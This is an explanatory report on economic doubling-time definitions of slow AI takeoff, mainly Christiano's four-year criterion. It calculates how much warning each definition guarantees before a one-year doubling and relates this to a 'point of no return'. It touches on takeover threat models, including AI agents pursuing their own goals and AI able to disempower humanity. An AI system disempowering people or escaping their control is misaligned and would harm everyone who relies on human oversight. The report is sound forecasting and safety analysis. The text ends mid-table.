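# How much warning do economic doubling-time definitions of slow AI takeoff guarantee?

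## The four-year doubling criterion and why it was proposed

An AI "takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. Researchers disagree about how quickly this would happen and about what to measure. In February 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test based on the size of the world economy. A takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Many people who work on AI risk adopted the test, and people often assume that a slow takeoff in this sense would bring years of visible warning. Whether it would depends partly on arithmetic and partly on when people lose the power to act.

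### World output and doubling times

World output, or gross world product (GWP), is the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world economy produces in a year. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* forecast that it would grow 3.0% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027. By October the IMF had raised its 2026 forecast to 3.1%, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Three per cent a year is a reasonable approximation of ordinary growth.

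Growth compounds, so output that grows at a steady yearly rate *g* doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. This period is called the doubling time.

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Output after four years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 years | 1.13 |
| 5% | 14.2 years | 1.22 |
| 19% | 4.0 years | 2.01 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 2.86 |
| 41% | 2.0 years | 3.95 |
| 100% | 1 year | 16 |

The world economy ordinarily grows by about an eighth in four years, whereas Christiano's test requires it to double. The figures in the table are for steady growth, but a real four-year doubling could include both slow and fast years.

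Doubling times make it easy to compare eras whose growth rates differ enormously. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, cites estimates by the economist Robin Hanson of 224,000 years for hunter-gatherer society, 909 years for farming society and 6.3 years for industrial society. (The world has not reached the industrial figure, since in Hanson's model it is still a mixture of farming and industry.) Another jump of similar size would reduce the doubling time to about two weeks.

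Current forecasts for AI-driven growth span most of the table. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects several from people close to the industry: 10–15% a year from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic; 30% or more from the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner; and "economic doublings" from the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas. Moll and Imas, both economists, think 4–5% is a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. Four-year doubling is a demanding standard by comparison. Even if the whole world grew at 15% a year, the top of Amodei's range, output would take about five years to double, too slow to meet the criterion.

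### From calendar time to economic growth

Before Christiano's proposal, people usually described takeoff by how much calendar time it took. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, defined takeoff as the transition from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually every field. He called it fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries.

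It is difficult to say when a takeoff starts and ends. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) gives Bostrom's categories and adds that the criteria for a takeoff having occurred are generally ambiguous. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra makes the same complaint in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026). She calls both of the usual endpoints, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, "very slippery", and prefers to define takeoff by AI's effects on the outside world.

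Christiano's definition does this with a single statistic. As AI Impacts reproduce it, slow takeoff means that there will be "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles", and that this interval will come "before the first 1 year interval in which world output doubles". A second clause, in brackets, extends the pattern: "we'll see an 8 year doubling before a 2 year doubling, etc." In terms of steady growth rates, the first clause puts a spell averaging 19% a year ahead of the first year of 100%, and the second puts a spell averaging 9% ahead of one averaging 41%. The "etc." continues the ladder downwards, with sixteen years before four. People usually quote the first clause alone, and here that clause is the four-year criterion. With its slower counterparts added, it becomes the chained criterion. (The word "before" hides an ambiguity, since the longer doubling might have to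 finish before the shorter one starts or only before it ends.)

The new definition changed what was being measured as well as the unit. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish capability takeoff, the speed at which AI itself improves around human level, from impact takeoff, the speed at which its effect on the world increases. Bostrom's categories time capability takeoff, while Christiano's test measures impact takeoff. "Slow" also means very different things on the two scales. A transformation that takes five or six years could pass Christiano's test for slowness but would be moderate on Bostrom's scale.

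### The argument for a slow takeoff

Christiano offered the definition as a prediction. He argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, because worse versions are easier to make. The slightly worse AI would have almost as large an impact on economic growth and military power, so weaker systems should transform the world first. An AI that could raise growth to 100% a year would follow one that could raise it to perhaps 50%, and Christiano thought the gap between them would probably be years, rather than months or decades. He described the fast view as one in which growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%.

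He thought the argument had a great track record in the history of technology, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. Long-run economic data also give it some support. AI Impacts looked for any time when world output had doubled in *n* years without first having completed a doubling in 4*n* years or less, and found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as little as four thousand years, and something similar probably happened between 10,000 and 4000 BC. The pattern has held since then. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the estimates for early periods are very sparse and the older exception appears to coincide with the beginning of agriculture, the kind of transition people compare to an AI takeoff.

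Christiano considered the comparison between chimpanzees and humans the best argument against his view. Chimpanzee brains are about a third the size of human brains, but chimpanzees have had far less than a third of humanity's effect on the planet. If AI developed in the same way, a chimp-level system would be of little use, and a human-level system would arrive while the economy was still growing normally. Christiano replied that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for technology or science, so it missed large possible gains in those abilities. He argued that AI developers would make such gains early because they want their systems to be useful.

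In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of an exchange between the two, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of fast takeoff, responds to the essay passage by passage. He grants that some slightly worse AI will exist beforehand, but he rejects the inference from a nearly complete technology to a nearly complete impact. The first nuclear reactor was almost critical an hour before it went critical, but nobody could have powered anything with it then. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but he points out that these were not just Flyers that flew 80% slower. He asks which cryptocurrency had nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and a tenth of its transactions. On the chimpanzees, he replies that whatever evolution was selecting for, the human case shows that a modest change in design can open up a very wide range of abilities at once. He expects growth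 to stay at around 5% a year until AI kills everyone.

Scott Alexander observes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that trading examples does not settle the disagreement, because there are enough past inventions to support either side. The disagreement is about how steeply economic impact falls when capability falls a little. If it falls gently, AI systems short of the most powerful kind can double the economy over four years. If AI is only modestly useful below some threshold, output can stay close to its old path until a system crosses that threshold. Alexander reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

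The question mattered because it affected strategy. Christiano concluded that extremely powerful AI would emerge in "a world where crazy stuff is already happening", whereas he thought others were planning for a world much like that of 2018, except that one group was about to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. He expected it to become obvious well before any catastrophe that AI would transform the world, which would give researchers some time to try different approaches to safety and policymakers time to understand and respond. Alexander draws the same contrast. In a slow takeoff, people can test systems somewhat below human level and bring governments on board. In a fast one, they must work out the technical solutions in advance, without such systems to test.

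The four-year criterion is associated with warning, but Christiano cautioned that the whole process would take only a few years, in a world changing very quickly, and that people could easily fail if they had not prepared. Later discussion often omits this caution. Yudkowsky doubted even the milder claim that visible upheaval would focus people's attention. He pointed to Covid, which everyone could see, yet governments did not build vaccine factories as fast as he thought the situation required.

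### Why "slow" misleads

Takeoff speed, in Christiano's sense, concerns how much the economy has already changed by the time powerful AI arrives, while timelines concern when it arrives. The definition of "slow takeoff" doesn't imply that powerful AI is a long way off or that it will arrive at a leisurely pace, though a newcomer could reasonably suppose either from the name.

Imagine two worlds in which extremely powerful AI appears in 2040. Output grows at 3% a year until then in the first world, but doubles between 2035 and 2039 in the second. The second world has the slow takeoff, yet AI upends its economy sooner. Alexander makes this point with a graph in *Davidson on takeoff speeds*: when the two curves are overlaid, the "slow" one is higher at every point.

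That picture assumes the same end date for both worlds, which Yudkowsky objected to. In his exchange with Christiano, he argued that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects at a later date, and that when superintelligence becomes reachable depends on how one thinks AI progresses. He would draw the slow curve starting to climb a little before the fast one peaks, and peaking after it. So the definition alone does not determine which kind of takeoff comes first.

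There are reasons to think a slow takeoff might arrive sooner than a fast one. The LessWrong writer Raemon, in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, weakly expects a smooth takeoff to arrive sooner on average, because each generation of AI helps to build the next, while in a sudden takeoff nobody applies AI seriously to AI development until near the end. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* contains the converse argument, that a slow, continuous takeoff is more likely if timelines are short. Raemon wants the field to say "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", and worries that policymakers who hear "slow" will plan for a distant event. For a long time, he also took "slow" to mean that takeoff was far off.

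By 2026 the word "slow" covered an even wider range of views. Cotra suspects that many people who are relaxed about AI risk expect AGI within a few years but think it will change the physical world very gradually, or hardly at all. Her own circle uses "slow takeoff" for a transition that still goes from automated science to an unrecognisable world "within a matter of years".

### The response window

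Bostrom was interested in takeoff speed for practical reasons. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to his chapter on the subject, notes that the speed affects which responses are feasible. A long boom helps only if people can still do something useful during it, so estimating how much warning it gives also requires knowing when it becomes too late to act.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the corresponding author of the AI Impacts study, calls that date the point of no return. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he defines it as the day people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. It could be the day someone deploys a dangerous system, the day such a system finishes training, or a time years earlier when less advanced AI has already sent things off course, so it may not coincide with any visible disaster. Kokotajlo adds that people would probably lose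 their influence over the future gradually rather than on a single day. A single date is still a useful simplification for measuring time.

The response window is the time between a recognisable sign of takeoff and the point of no return. The four-year criterion doesn't determine when either occurs, because it only specifies the order of two economic events. If output doubles between 2035 and 2039 and the point of no return falls in 2037, the last two years of the boom come too late for prevention. If the point of no return falls in 2034, before the boom begins, the boom gives no usable warning, and Kokotajlo's argument makes this a real possibility.

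To judge whether the criterion ensures time to respond, we therefore need to know how much warning the definition alone guarantees and whether that warning comes while people can still act on it.

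## How much warning the four-year criterion guarantees

Christiano's definition of slow takeoff requires a four-year interval in which world output doubles before it doubles within one year. Growth can be ordinary for most of that interval, so a slow takeoff need not bring four years of visible upheaval. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander calls the four-year doubling an intermediate phase, followed by a "truly crazy phase" in which output doubles within a year, but "phase" suggests something more lasting than the definition requires. On one reading of "before", the criterion guarantees no warning, and on the other it guarantees about ten months before the first one-year doubling begins, provided growth never slows once it has picked up.

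The bounds below are original calculations based on Christiano's wording. They assume that world growth without AI-driven acceleration, the baseline, is 3% a year. Warning starts when growth becomes abnormal, meaning clearly above baseline and not a recovery from a recession, war or pandemic. These are the shortest warnings the definition allows, and the likely warnings may be much longer. The bounds apply only to a slow takeoff, because the definition guarantees no warning before a fast one.

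### Two readings of "before"

On the loose reading, the four-year doubling has to end before the first one-year doubling ends. On the strict reading, it has to end before the first one-year doubling begins.

Both readings are in use. Kokotajlo's paraphrase in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* is strict: output doubles in four years "before the start of" the first one-year doubling. AI Impacts also used the strict reading when they searched the historical record, checking whether the longer doubling was complete before the shorter one began. The forecasting site Metaculus has used looser language. Its question *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022), on the eight-year version of the test, compares the dates on which the two doublings finish. An older Metaculus question, *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which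 world output* (2018), repeats Christiano's sentence and is ambiguous in the same way.

The loose reading turns out to be empty. Write Y(t) for world output at time t, in years. Growth over the last four years is growth over the last year multiplied by growth over the three years before that:

Y(t) / Y(t−4) = [Y(t) / Y(t−1)] × [Y(t−1) / Y(t−4)]

If output has been rising, the last term is greater than 1, so the four-year growth factor is larger than the one-year factor. This means that when output has doubled over the past year, it has more than doubled over the past four years. Because output rises continuously, without jumps, the four-year factor must have passed 2 slightly before the one-year factor did, so every such path passes the test.

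On the loose reading, even Christiano's own picture of a fast takeoff, a leap from 3% growth to 3,000%, counts as slow. If annual growth made that leap overnight, output would complete a four-year doubling after about 62 days and a one-year doubling after about 71, a gap of nine or ten days.

Yudkowsky's objection to the criterion makes sense only on the strict reading. In the published exchange Yudkowsky and Christiano, he considers counting an AI's consumption of the solar system over a few days as the first one-year doubling. He says that if this counts, he is happy to argue that no four-year doubling will come before it. On the loose reading he would lose the argument, because output rising that steeply still passes through a four-year doubling.

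There are two exceptions to the rule that a four-year doubling finishes before a one-year doubling, and neither gives more warning. First, if output falls beforehand, a one-year doubling can happen without a four-year one. For example, an economy that shrinks from 100 to 60 over three years and rebounds to 120 in the fourth has doubled in one year but grown only 20% in four. Second, annual statistics can show both doublings in the same year. This happens if growth is 3% a year for three years and 100% in the fourth. If growth is steady within each year, finer data would show the four-year doubling finishing about seven weeks before the one-year doubling.

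The ambiguity makes some forecasts hard to interpret. Forecasters gave the eight-year question a 61% chance of resolving yes. Under the literal reading, the answer is almost certainly yes if a two-year doubling ever happens, so the remaining 39% may be the probability that none does. Forecasters may instead have had the strict reading in mind, which fits Christiano's phrase "a complete 4 year interval" better and is the only reading under which the criterion separates slow takeoffs from fast ones.

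### What a four-year doubling can look like

On the strict reading, at least four years separate the start of the four-year doubling from the start of the first one-year doubling. This is probably why the criterion seems to guarantee four years' warning. But the one-year doubling can start as soon as the four-year doubling ends, and growth can look normal until late in those four years.

Each row of this table describes an economy that doubles in four years. They differ in how many of those years are abnormal.

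| Abnormal years | Growth in years 1 to 4 | Output after three years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18.9%, 18.9%, 18.9%, 18.9% | 1.68 |
| 3 | 3%, 24.8%, 24.8%, 24.8% | 1.60 |
| 2 | 3%, 3%, 37.3%, 37.3% | 1.46 |
| 1 | 3%, 3%, 3%, 83.0% | 1.09 |

Alexander's "phase" suggests the steady 19% economy, in which something extraordinary is plainly happening from the first year. In the 3%-3%-3%-83% economy, output is only 9% higher after three years, just as it would be if AI had no effect on growth. It then rises by 83% in a single year, which completes the doubling. If output doubles again in the fifth year, the takeoff is slow by the strict reading. Counting from the start of the four-year interval would give this world four years of warning, even though growth looked normal for the first three.

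Some people have proposed that paths of roughly this shape are realistic. The LessWrong post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. The AI part can accelerate for years while it is too small to affect total output much, so output looks normal until AI is close to transforming the world. Christiano responded with a simple model in which AI output triples every year and the economy does double over the preceding four years, so a typical warning could be longer than the minimum.

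### The shortest spell of abnormal growth

The 83% economy has one abnormal year before its one-year doubling begins, which is slightly more than the minimum. To find the minimum, suppose growth stays at 3% until some date, then rises and never slows. Let d be the number of years from that date to the start of the first one-year doubling.

Logarithms turn compound growth into addition. Output doubles when its logarithmic growth adds up to ln 2, or about 0.693. A year of 3% growth contributes b = ln 1.03, or about 0.0296, and a year of 100% growth contributes the full 0.693.

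Growth cannot exceed 100% a year during the d years. Because growth never slows, exceeding that rate would mean a one-year doubling had already begun. The abnormal spell therefore contributes at most d × ln 2.

Because growth never slows, the four-year interval with the most growth is the latest one available, which ends just as the one-year doubling begins. It contains 4 − d years at baseline and d abnormal years. For output to double over it,

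(4 − d) × b + d × ln 2 ≥ ln 2

and rearranging gives

d ≥ (ln 2 − 4b) / (ln 2 − b) = 0.575 / 0.664 ≈ 0.87 years.

So the strict reading guarantees a little over ten months of abnormal growth before the first one-year doubling begins. Adding the year of the doubling itself gives 1.87 years, or about 22 months, from the start of abnormal growth to the end of that doubling.

The guaranteed warning does not depend much on the rate of ordinary growth. It is 0.91 years if ordinary growth is 2% and 0.82 years if it is 4%. Faster ordinary growth shortens the warning because the ordinary years cover more of the doubling, which leaves less to be covered by abnormal growth.

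An economy can come arbitrarily close to the bound without reaching it. Suppose growth jumps from 3% to 99% a year, stays there for ten and a half months and then rises to 100%. A four-year doubling finishes just as the first one-year doubling starts, so the takeoff is slow. Now suppose growth jumps straight from 3% to 100%. The first one-year doubling starts immediately, with no four-year doubling before it, so the takeoff is fast. A year after the jump, output in the two cases differs by less than half a per cent. People would have nearly the same experience and opportunity to respond in both, yet by this measure they get ten months of warning in the first case and none in the second. The difference comes entirely from the date on which the one-year doubling starts, which nobody could identify at the time.

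### If growth can slow down

Ten months is a guarantee only for growth that never slows. Without that assumption, the minimum can shrink towards zero.

Suppose an economy that has been growing at 3% a year expands by 79% in three months. Combined with the previous 45 months of ordinary growth, this completes a four-year doubling. Growth then returns to an annual rate of 3% for nine months, after which output rises by 96% in three months. The first one-year doubling runs from the end of the first burst to the end of the second. Abnormal growth therefore gives only three months of warning before the one-year doubling starts. If each burst takes a week instead, with its size adjusted slightly, there is only a week of warning.

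The example works only if growth pauses after the first burst. If rapid growth had continued, output would have doubled first over some one-year interval starting during the burst, and the takeoff would have failed the strict test. The world economy seems very unlikely to expand by 79% in three months and then return to normal, so the example is a poor forecast. But it shows that the ten-month figure depends on an assumption about the shape of growth that the definition doesn't contain.

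The criterion still guarantees one year of warning, however uneven growth is, because the four-year doubling must be complete by the time the one-year doubling begins, and a one-year doubling takes a year. Two years' worth of growth may occur within a few weeks at either end, but the year between remains.

If output can fall as well as slow down, even that year may contain no sign of AI's effects until its last days. Suppose a war or pandemic halves world output, which then recovers within four years. The recovery is a four-year doubling, so a later takeoff would count as slow even if growth jumped from 3% to 3,000% overnight. The criterion also sets no maximum gap between the two doublings. A boom followed by forty years of ordinary growth and then explosive growth would satisfy it, though by then few people would regard the boom as a warning.

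### The chained criterion

The slower clauses of the chained criterion, eight years before two and sixteen before four, add most of the guaranteed warning.

The same derivation works for each of them. If growth never slows, the first n-year doubling cannot begin until abnormal growth has lasted at least

(ln 2 − 4nb) / (ln 2 / n − b) years.

For n = 2 this is 1.44 years, so the first two-year doubling ends at least 3.44 years after abnormal growth begins. A one-year doubling cannot end sooner, because output that has doubled in one year has also at least doubled in two. The loose reading is empty for the same reason. The one-year doubling must therefore start at least 2.44 years after abnormal growth begins. In the economy that comes closest to this bound, output grows at just over 41% a year for nearly three and a half years, and then growth explodes.

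For n = 4 the formula gives 1.53 years, so the first four-year doubling ends at least 5.53 years in. On the strict reading, the one-year doubling cannot begin until then, so the shortest path is about five and a half years of 19% annual growth followed by a jump to 100%.

| Clauses in force (strict reading) | Minimum abnormal growth before the first one-year doubling begins | Before it ends |
|---|---|---|
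| Four before one | 0.87 years | 1.87 years |
| Adding eight before two | 2.44 years | 3.44 years |
| Adding sixteen before four | 5.53 years | 6.53 years |

If one keeps sixteen-before-four strict but reads four-before-one loosely, the last row falls by a year, to about 4.5 and 5.5 years.

The chained criterion does not support adding up successive doubling times to get a longer warning, because Christiano's intervals may overlap and may include ordinary years from before the acceleration. World output now takes about 23 years to double. If each doubling had to take at least a quarter as long as the one before, the next would take nearly six years and the one after that about a year and a half. Adding these would give more than seven years before a doubling in under a year could begin, but only if the doublings ran one after another, starting now.

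The sixteen-before-four clause may already be satisfied. A sixteen-year doubling requires average growth of only 4.4% a year, and world output grew by almost 5% a year between 1950 and 1973. If that post-war boom counts, the clause adds no future warning, and the guarantee goes back to 2.44 years. Christiano's "we'll see" suggests that he meant doublings still to come, but AI Impacts accepted any earlier doubling in their historical test, and on that approach the boom would count. They also applied the pattern to every length of doubling, including lengths between Christiano's examples. One of these, twelve-before-three, would raise the minimum to about 3.7 years, because a twelve-year doubling needs growth of about 6% a year and has not happened yet.

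The commonly quoted four-before-one criterion can count a takeoff with ten months of warning as slow, but it can also count one with years of warning as fast. Suppose the world economy grows at 15% a year for a decade and then growth leaps to 3,000%. At 15%, output rises by only about 75% in four years, so the takeoff is fast by the strict four-year criterion. Yet people have had more than nine years of growth at five times the normal rate before the first one-year doubling begins. The same takeoff counts as slow under both the eight-before-two and sixteen-before-four criteria.

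### When anyone could know

All of these figures measure warning from the point when growth becomes abnormal. Someone who waited for the criterion itself to be met would have less time, because nobody can confirm a doubling until it is complete.

In the 3%-3%-3%-83% economy, if growth is steady within the fourth year, output rises by about 35% in the first six months of that year. That would be extraordinary economic news, but output would still be only 50% higher than it was four years earlier. The four-year doubling is complete at the end of the year, just as the one-year doubling begins. Official figures would confirm the four-year doubling only after a publication lag.

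The slower doublings are better alarms because they finish sooner. Under the strict chained criterion, and as long as output never falls, these minimum gaps hold even if growth is uneven:

| Doubling just completed | Minimum time until the first one-year doubling begins | Until it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Four-year | None | 1 year |
| Eight-year | 1 year | 2 years |
| Sixteen-year | 4 years | 5 years |

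The eight-year doubling is probably the most useful of the three. It requires average growth of 9% a year, which the world economy has never sustained for eight years, so it would be hard to dismiss as an ordinary boom. A sixteen-year doubling comes earlier but is much less distinctive, since the post-war economy doubled that fast without AI.

People also could not tell during the acceleration whether the takeoff would be slow. That depends on whether a four-year doubling finishes before a one-year doubling starts, and no one can confirm that a one-year doubling has started until a year later. Someone who sees growth jump to 40% knows that something extraordinary is happening, but can't use the definition to work out whether they have several years left or a few weeks. To use even the full ten-month minimum, a government would have to act on the abnormal growth itself, before output had doubled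 over any four-year period.

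## How much warning other growth-based definitions guarantee

The four-year criterion guarantees some warning only because, on the strict reading, it rules out certain paths, such as a leap straight from 3% growth to 100%. Other researchers have used different growth figures to define takeoff or the AI that causes it. Some of these definitions also restrict the path that output can take, and only those can guarantee warning. Others name a point on the path, such as the first year of 30% growth, without restricting growth before it. The minimum figures are again this report's own calculations.

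### The ratio between successive doublings

In his *Takeoff speeds report* for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson treats Christiano's definition as a claim about the ratio of each doubling time of world output to the next. If output took 24 years to double, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios would be 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls ratios of 2 or less a slow takeoff and ratios of 4 or more a fast one, and he doesn't name the ratios in between.

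Each of these doublings starts when the previous one ends, so their lengths can be added, unlike those in the chained criterion. Suppose output has just finished a 24-year doubling and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The next four take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 years, and the fifth takes nine months. The first doubling that takes a year or less therefore starts 22.5 years after the 24-year doubling ends.

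| Largest ratio allowed | Successive doubling times (years) | Years before the first doubling of a year or less begins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24, 12, 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 24, 6, 1.5, 0.375 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 24, 3, 0.375 | 3 |

Davidson's slow takeoff therefore guarantees 22.5 years of warning, and any takeoff slower than his fast category gives more than 7.5 years. A fast takeoff has no guaranteed minimum, because the ratio has no upper limit.

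The category can still be a poor guide to the length of the warning. In Davidson's example, successive doublings take 24, 8, 2 and 1 years. He would call this fast because the drop from 8 to 2 years is a ratio of 4, yet ten years pass between the end of the 24-year doubling and the start of the one-year doubling. If the doublings took 24, 6.1, 1.6 and 0.41 years, no ratio would reach 4, but the warning, measured the same way up to the start of the last doubling, would be only 7.7 years.

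The rule also doesn't specify when to start counting doublings. Suppose growth jumps overnight from 3% to 41% a year, which cuts the doubling time from about 23 years to two. If a doubling finishes on the day of the jump, the ratio between that doubling time and the next is nearly 12, and the takeoff is fast. If the jump comes 5.3 years into a doubling, that doubling takes about 6.8 years. The ratios between it and the doublings before and after are both about 3.4, so the same jump no longer counts as fast.

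How much of the warning people would notice depends on whether the rule has to hold wherever the count starts or for only one count. If it has to hold wherever the count starts, we can start on the day growth picks up, and all 22.5 or 7.5 years are abnormal. If it has to hold for only one count, the early doublings can include ordinary years. With a ratio of 4, growth could stay ordinary for the first 4.8 years of the six-year doubling and then run at 59% a year until the end of the next one, so people would see 2.7 years of abnormal growth. The equivalent minimum is 14.5 years for a ratio of 2 and four months for a ratio of 8, provided growth never slows. Output could also double over some twelve-month interval that starts before the counted doubling, which would shorten the warning further.

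Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* explains the intuition behind Christiano's definition by saying that AI has a moderately transformative impact for eight years before it has a massive one. But Christiano's eight-year clause guarantees less than a year and a half of abnormal growth before the first two-year doubling begins. A ratio limit of 2 comes much closer to what Davidson describes, but only because it excludes so many paths. Adopting it in place of the four-year criterion would mean that fewer possible futures count as slow, without giving anyone more time to respond.

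### The time from 5% growth to 20%

Davidson also measures takeoff as the number of years annual world growth takes to rise from 5% to 20%. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, he considers 5% growth a good sign that "crazy stuff is happening" because it is well above the recent rate of 3%. World growth last exceeded 5% in a single year in 2006, and its five-year average last did so in 1974. He would count only growth that comes mainly from advances in frontier technology, not recoveries from wars and disasters. By 20%, he expects people to be struggling to keep up.

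Output growing at 20% a year doubles in 3.8 years, so the period Davidson measures ends when growth reaches about the pace of a steady four-year doubling. In a gradual takeoff, most of that period would come before the four-year doubling started.

The metric measures how long takeoff lasts but sets no minimum. If annual growth jumped overnight from 3% to 3,000%, growth over the previous twelve months would pass 5% after two days and 20% after about sixteen, so the measured takeoff would last about two weeks.

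Davidson's metric can also give a short time for a takeoff that the four-year criterion labels slow, and a long time for one it labels fast. In the earlier example of a slow takeoff that begins with a jump from 3% growth to 99%, twelve-month growth rises from 5% to 20% in under eleven weeks. In the example of a fast takeoff that follows a decade of 15% growth, the same rise takes nearly ten years. In both cases, his metric is a better guide to people's chance to react than the slow or fast label.

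Davidson finds measures in years easier to understand than ratios, but thinks their endpoints are more arbitrary. People can't use either kind to tell how much time remains. They can start counting once growth passes 5%, but a single year above 5%, as in the 2006 boom, is weak evidence that a takeoff has begun, and they still have to forecast when growth will reach 20%.

### Single growth thresholds

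Researchers often ask whether AI will cause "explosive growth", which Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy defines as growth in world output of more than 30% a year. That is about ten times today's rate. Growth has risen tenfold before, from 0.03% to 0.3% over thousands of years and then from 0.3% to 3% over a few hundred. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the term more loosely, for an acceleration of roughly an order of magnitude.

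Forecasting questions have turned the idea into tests that can be scored. Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) asks whether growth will reach 30% in any of the 15 years after human-level AI. Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (2021) instead uses the first year in which world output is 25% higher than in every previous year. Comparing output with every previous year excludes recoveries. If output fell from 100 to 75 and returned to 100 a year later, that 33% growth would pass a simple 30% test but not this one, because output would only have matched its earlier level.

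Neither the 25% nor the 30% growth threshold guarantees any warning. Growth can be 3% in one year and 30% in the next, so the first year of abnormal growth can also be the year that reaches the threshold. The thresholds don't guarantee any time afterwards either, since the first year of at least 30% growth could also be the first year of at least 100% growth. In a gradual acceleration, the warning comes rather late, because growth passes the 19% needed for a steady four-year doubling before it reaches 25% or 30%.

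The 25% question asks how many years "before (or after)" AGI the record year will come, so the economic signal may not come before AGI. The median forecast was that it would come about four years after AGI.

### Transformative AI

Ajeya Cotra's definition of "transformative AI" also involves a tenfold rise in growth, but it depends on what AI could do. In the interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan 2021), she defines transformative AI as software with as much impact as the industrial or agricultural revolution. More concretely, it is AI that would cause the economy to double every two and a half years instead of every 25. In her forecasts, she looks for a single trained model that would have this effect if people ran many copies and used them everywhere.

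The word "if" makes this definition different from a growth threshold. Open Philanthropy's report summarises Cotra's definition as AI that drives world growth to 20–30% a year, which sounds like something statistics would eventually confirm. On her conditional version, a model could qualify on the day it finishes training, before anyone outside the laboratory has used it and while output is still growing at 3% a year. Faster growth might follow years later, or never, if people decided not to deploy the model.

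Convergence Analysis' *Transformative AI and Scenario Planning for AI X-risk* also distinguishes the date when someone develops transformative AI from the date when it transforms society. It argues that the gap may be short, partly because people now adopt technologies faster than they used to. It adds that "adoption" may be the wrong concept for AI agents that pursue their own goals, since the pace of change would then depend on those goals and the agents' abilities.

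Growth could also accelerate before any single model meets Cotra's test. She told Filan that a collection of specialised systems might transform the economy first. To estimate how much computation a transformative model needs, she imagines dropping it into today's economy, where it would double output within a couple of years. Weaker systems may already have raised growth by the time such a model exists, in which case its arrival would raise growth less than tenfold.

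The definition therefore guarantees no economic warning before transformative AI is developed, and no interval between that development and fast growth. It could in principle provide an earlier warning than any output figure, because it doesn't depend on deployment. But before a model is widely used, nobody can observe what would happen if everyone used it. People would have to estimate this from the model's abilities, and they would probably disagree.

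### The value that AI adds

A growing AI sector can go unnoticed in total output for some time, so another option is to track AI's own contribution. The *Takeoff speeds report* suggests measuring from the point when AI adds about $5 trillion a year to world output. Davidson puts world output at roughly $100 trillion, about half of which goes to workers, so $5 trillion is the pay for about a tenth of all paid work.

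AI could reach this marker while overall growth still looked fairly normal. If its contribution built up to $5 trillion over five years and the rest of the economy grew at 3%, total growth would average about 3.9% a year, which is below Davidson's own 5% threshold. However, the marker is harder to measure than a growth rate because it requires estimating what output would have been without AI.

How soon a one-year doubling follows depends on how quickly AI's contribution is growing. In Christiano's simple model from *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, total output is the sum of human and AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output stays at $100 trillion, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output also reaches $100 trillion, because the total then rises from $200 trillion to $400 trillion over the next year. AI output takes 2.7 years to grow from $5 trillion to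 $100 trillion.

| Yearly growth of AI output | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins | Time since AI output passed $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $100 trillion | 2.7 years |
| 4 times | $50 trillion | 1.7 years |
| 10 times | $12.5 trillion | 5 months |
| 22 times | $5 trillion | None |

If AI output only doubles each year, total output never quite doubles within a single year. The marker doesn't guarantee any particular interval, but with a measured growth rate for AI output, one could use it to roughly estimate the time left.

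In the same discussion, Christiano says his four-year criterion will very likely hold if AI revenue reaches tens of trillions of dollars before AI becomes transformative. If revenue reaches only tens or hundreds of billions, he thinks the result depends strongly on how people value speculative investments in AI. The $5 trillion marker falls between those cases. It could also come too late to be useful. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson gives about a 15% chance that AI will be adding less than $3 trillion a year when it first becomes able to disempower humanity.

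### The definitions compared

The guarantees in the first four rows of this table apply only if the takeoff turns out to satisfy the definition, and people living through it could not know whether it would. The last column shows what they could know while there was still time to act on it.

| Definition | Restricts the path? | What starts the clock | What stops it | Guaranteed minimum | Can people know in advance? |
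|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-year criterion (strict) | Yes | Growth becomes abnormal | First one-year doubling begins | 0.87 years, if growth never slows | No |
| Chained criterion (strict) | Yes | Growth becomes abnormal | First one-year doubling begins | 5.5 years, if growth never slows; 2.4 if the post-war boom counts | No |
| Every ratio 2 or less | Yes | A 24-year doubling ends | First counted doubling of a year or less begins | 22.5 years, including at least 14.5 of abnormal growth if growth never slows | No |
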